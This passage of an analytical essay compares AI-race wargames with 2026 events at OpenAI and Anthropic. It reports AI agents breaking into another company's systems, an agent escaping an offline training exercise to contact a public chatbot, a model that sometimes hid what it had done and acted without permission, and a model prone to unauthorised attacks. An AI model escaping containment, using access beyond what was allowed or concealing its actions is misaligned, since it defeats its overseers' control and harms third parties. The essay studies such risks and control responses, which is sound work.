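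The game's record as a forecast is mixed. Its pace of AI progress was more accurate than the designers expected, but their choice of companies was less successful. They included Microsoft mainly because it had invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019, and brought in startups only as outside shocks. Gruetzemacher and colleagues concede that startups went on to lead development of the most innovative AI. They also didn't specifically anticipate anything like the release of ChatGPT. By 2026 two former startups, OpenAI and Anthropic, were making the decisions that most resemble those in the game, but players don't usually represent either company.

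### What happened in 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, during a security test. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*, OpenAI then cut some of the connections its models might use to reach the internet, but kept others for purposes such as logging and authentication.

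On September 20 an agent got out again, contacting a public chatbot from a training exercise that was supposed to be offline. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Training, Tool-Use Of Top AI Models* reports that OpenAI stopped that training run and later decided to pause all other training of its most capable models, along with their evaluation and tool use. Training restarted on October 1, this time without internet access, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*.

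During the pause, OpenAI also cancelled the October release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra. The model had done worse than its predecessor in tests of whether it follows human intentions. CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* says that the model sometimes failed to disclose what it had done and went ahead with tasks without asking permission.

According to Lawfare, the US Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw two models in June. Anthropic had them back in use on July 1, less than three weeks later.

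OpenAI halted training, which counts as a pause in the terms used for the games, and held back GPT-6.1 Astra, which counts as a delay. Players of Intelligence Rising sometimes paused, but no team delayed deploying RTAI for safety reasons, so holding back GPT-6.1 Astra looks like the kind of decision that never occurred in the games.

### Why these events don't contradict the games

GPT-6.1 Astra wasn't RTAI, and no rival was about to win outright. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen 'GPT-6.1 Astra' Over Safety Failures* notes that Anthropic launched Sonnet 5.5 on the day OpenAI's decision became public. OpenAI might have lost some customers as a result, while a team that holds back RTAI may lose the whole game. OpenAI also gave up the product launch but not the research behind it, because it planned to keep the underlying model and train it further for later versions.

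The pause was also too short to show up in Intelligence Rising, where each turn covers two years. Even if it began on the day of the incident, it lasted 11 days, or about 1.5% of a turn. A team that paused that long before deploying would be recorded as not delaying at all. Turns in the AI Futures exercise are much shorter, so players there could at least argue about such a pause.

Short delays also carry much less risk of a rival finishing first. If a rival has a 50% chance of finishing within two years and is equally likely to finish on any day it is still working, its chance of finishing in the next 11 days is only about 1%. The team in the earlier example, which refused to wait a full turn, should be willing to wait 11 days if this makes its system much safer. Facilitators who want to know whether players are more reckless than real companies would have to offer them delays of this length.

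OpenAI's pause also began with a kind of accident that Intelligence Rising doesn't really cover. In the game, teams find out whether a system is safe when they deploy it, but the agent that escaped in September was still in training. Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns* reports that many of the known incidents involved internal models that OpenAI never planned to release. A facilitator could invent an accident before deployment, but the rules don't require one, so most teams probably never faced OpenAI's decision. In the AI Futures exercise, by contrast, the AI's player could try to escape on the first turn.

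The order against Anthropic partly fits the games. The government made Anthropic withdraw models that were already in use, and government teams in the games also tended to act only after companies had moved. But US government players very rarely used their strongest legal power over companies, whereas the real government made a leading AI company comply, at least for a few weeks.

### Do real institutions hold back more readily?

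The same events could suggest that the games make people look more reckless than they are. OpenAI stopped training its best models after an agent did little more than ask a chatbot some questions. It cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra the day before its annual developer conference, where it has often announced new products. Players in Intelligence Rising went ahead with deployment after hearing far worse warnings.

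Real companies have several reasons for caution that players lack. OpenAI has a head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, whose team tests models against a standard and who explained the decision in public. A company team in the game has two or three people, who handle safety along with research, lobbying and espionage. Players can't go to prison or lose their savings over their choices, and they come to no harm if they destroy the world in the game.

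OpenAI was also under outside pressure. Florida's attorney general had asked a court to stop it from deploying new models without external safety checks, and a Senate subcommittee was about to hold a hearing on rogue AI agents. OpenAI's agents had gained access to websites of the United Nations and the Australian government. In Intelligence Rising, courts and angry third parties matter only if the facilitator or another team brings them in.

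But this pressure might not last in a real race to RTAI. A government that fears losing to China could tell a company to hurry, as governments did in many of the games with companies they supported. A company that expects to win the race within weeks may also not worry much about a trial next year. The events of 2026 show that companies can hold back when courts and customers want them to, but they don't show what companies would do if their own government wanted them to go faster.

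Company leaders' statements are weaker evidence than their actions. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down, and OpenAI's Sam Altman and SpaceX's Elon Musk endorsed the idea, according to CNA. OpenAI and Anthropic also said they would slow their own pace. But company teams in the games also made speeches about safety while assigning most of their researchers to the next breakthrough.

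OpenAI's decision to train without internet access is more convincing, because it creates practical difficulties for the company. Steven Adler, who played the AI in one of the AI Futures sessions, had doubted that such a step would be worth the trouble for a company acting alone. He argued that cutting AI data centres off from the internet would practically mean moving research teams into them. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI θα εκπαιδεύει τα προηγμένα μοντέλα της χωρίς πρόσβαση στο διαδίκτυο* (2026) reports his view, and adds that Anthropic had started restricting its newest models' access two weeks before OpenAI's announcement. So OpenAI wasn't acting entirely alone, and it also reduced the difficulties by building a large store of saved web pages for its models to use.

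News coverage can make restraint look more common than it is, because a cancelled launch gets headlines and few reporters write about a company that released its model despite doubts. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* calls the cancellation rare for a major developer. OpenAI had gone ahead with GPT-6 Astra, which it rated "critical" for its ability to find and exploit security flaws. Mint reports that in simulations by the UK's AI Security Institute, GPT-6 Astra was more likely than two earlier OpenAI models to carry out unauthorised attacks.

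If real delays are rare, players may not be much more reckless than companies. The earlier estimate, based on 40 offers, is consistent with teams being willing to delay up to about 7% of the time. A real developer that holds back one finished system in 20 (5%) for safety reasons would fall within that range, so the games and the events of 2026 don't need different explanations. A company that held back one system in five would be clearly more cautious than the players.

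Researchers could test the games against the 2026 decisions, much as they tested role-play against finished conflicts. Organisers could give 20 groups a disguised version of what OpenAI knew in September, with the company and the accident changed, and ask what they would do in the next two weeks. If 15 groups paused, the players would look about as careful as the company was. If only two did, the argument that games exaggerate recklessness would be much stronger. Organisers should also include some decisions to go ahead, such as the release of GPT-6 Astra, so that a group can't score well just by always being cautious.

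They could then give another 20 groups the same briefing, except that a rival is a month away from a system that would give it a decisive lead. No company has publicly faced that situation yet. If most groups paused in the first version and hardly any did in the second, the restraint shown in 2026 would be a poor guide to how companies will behave at the end of a race.
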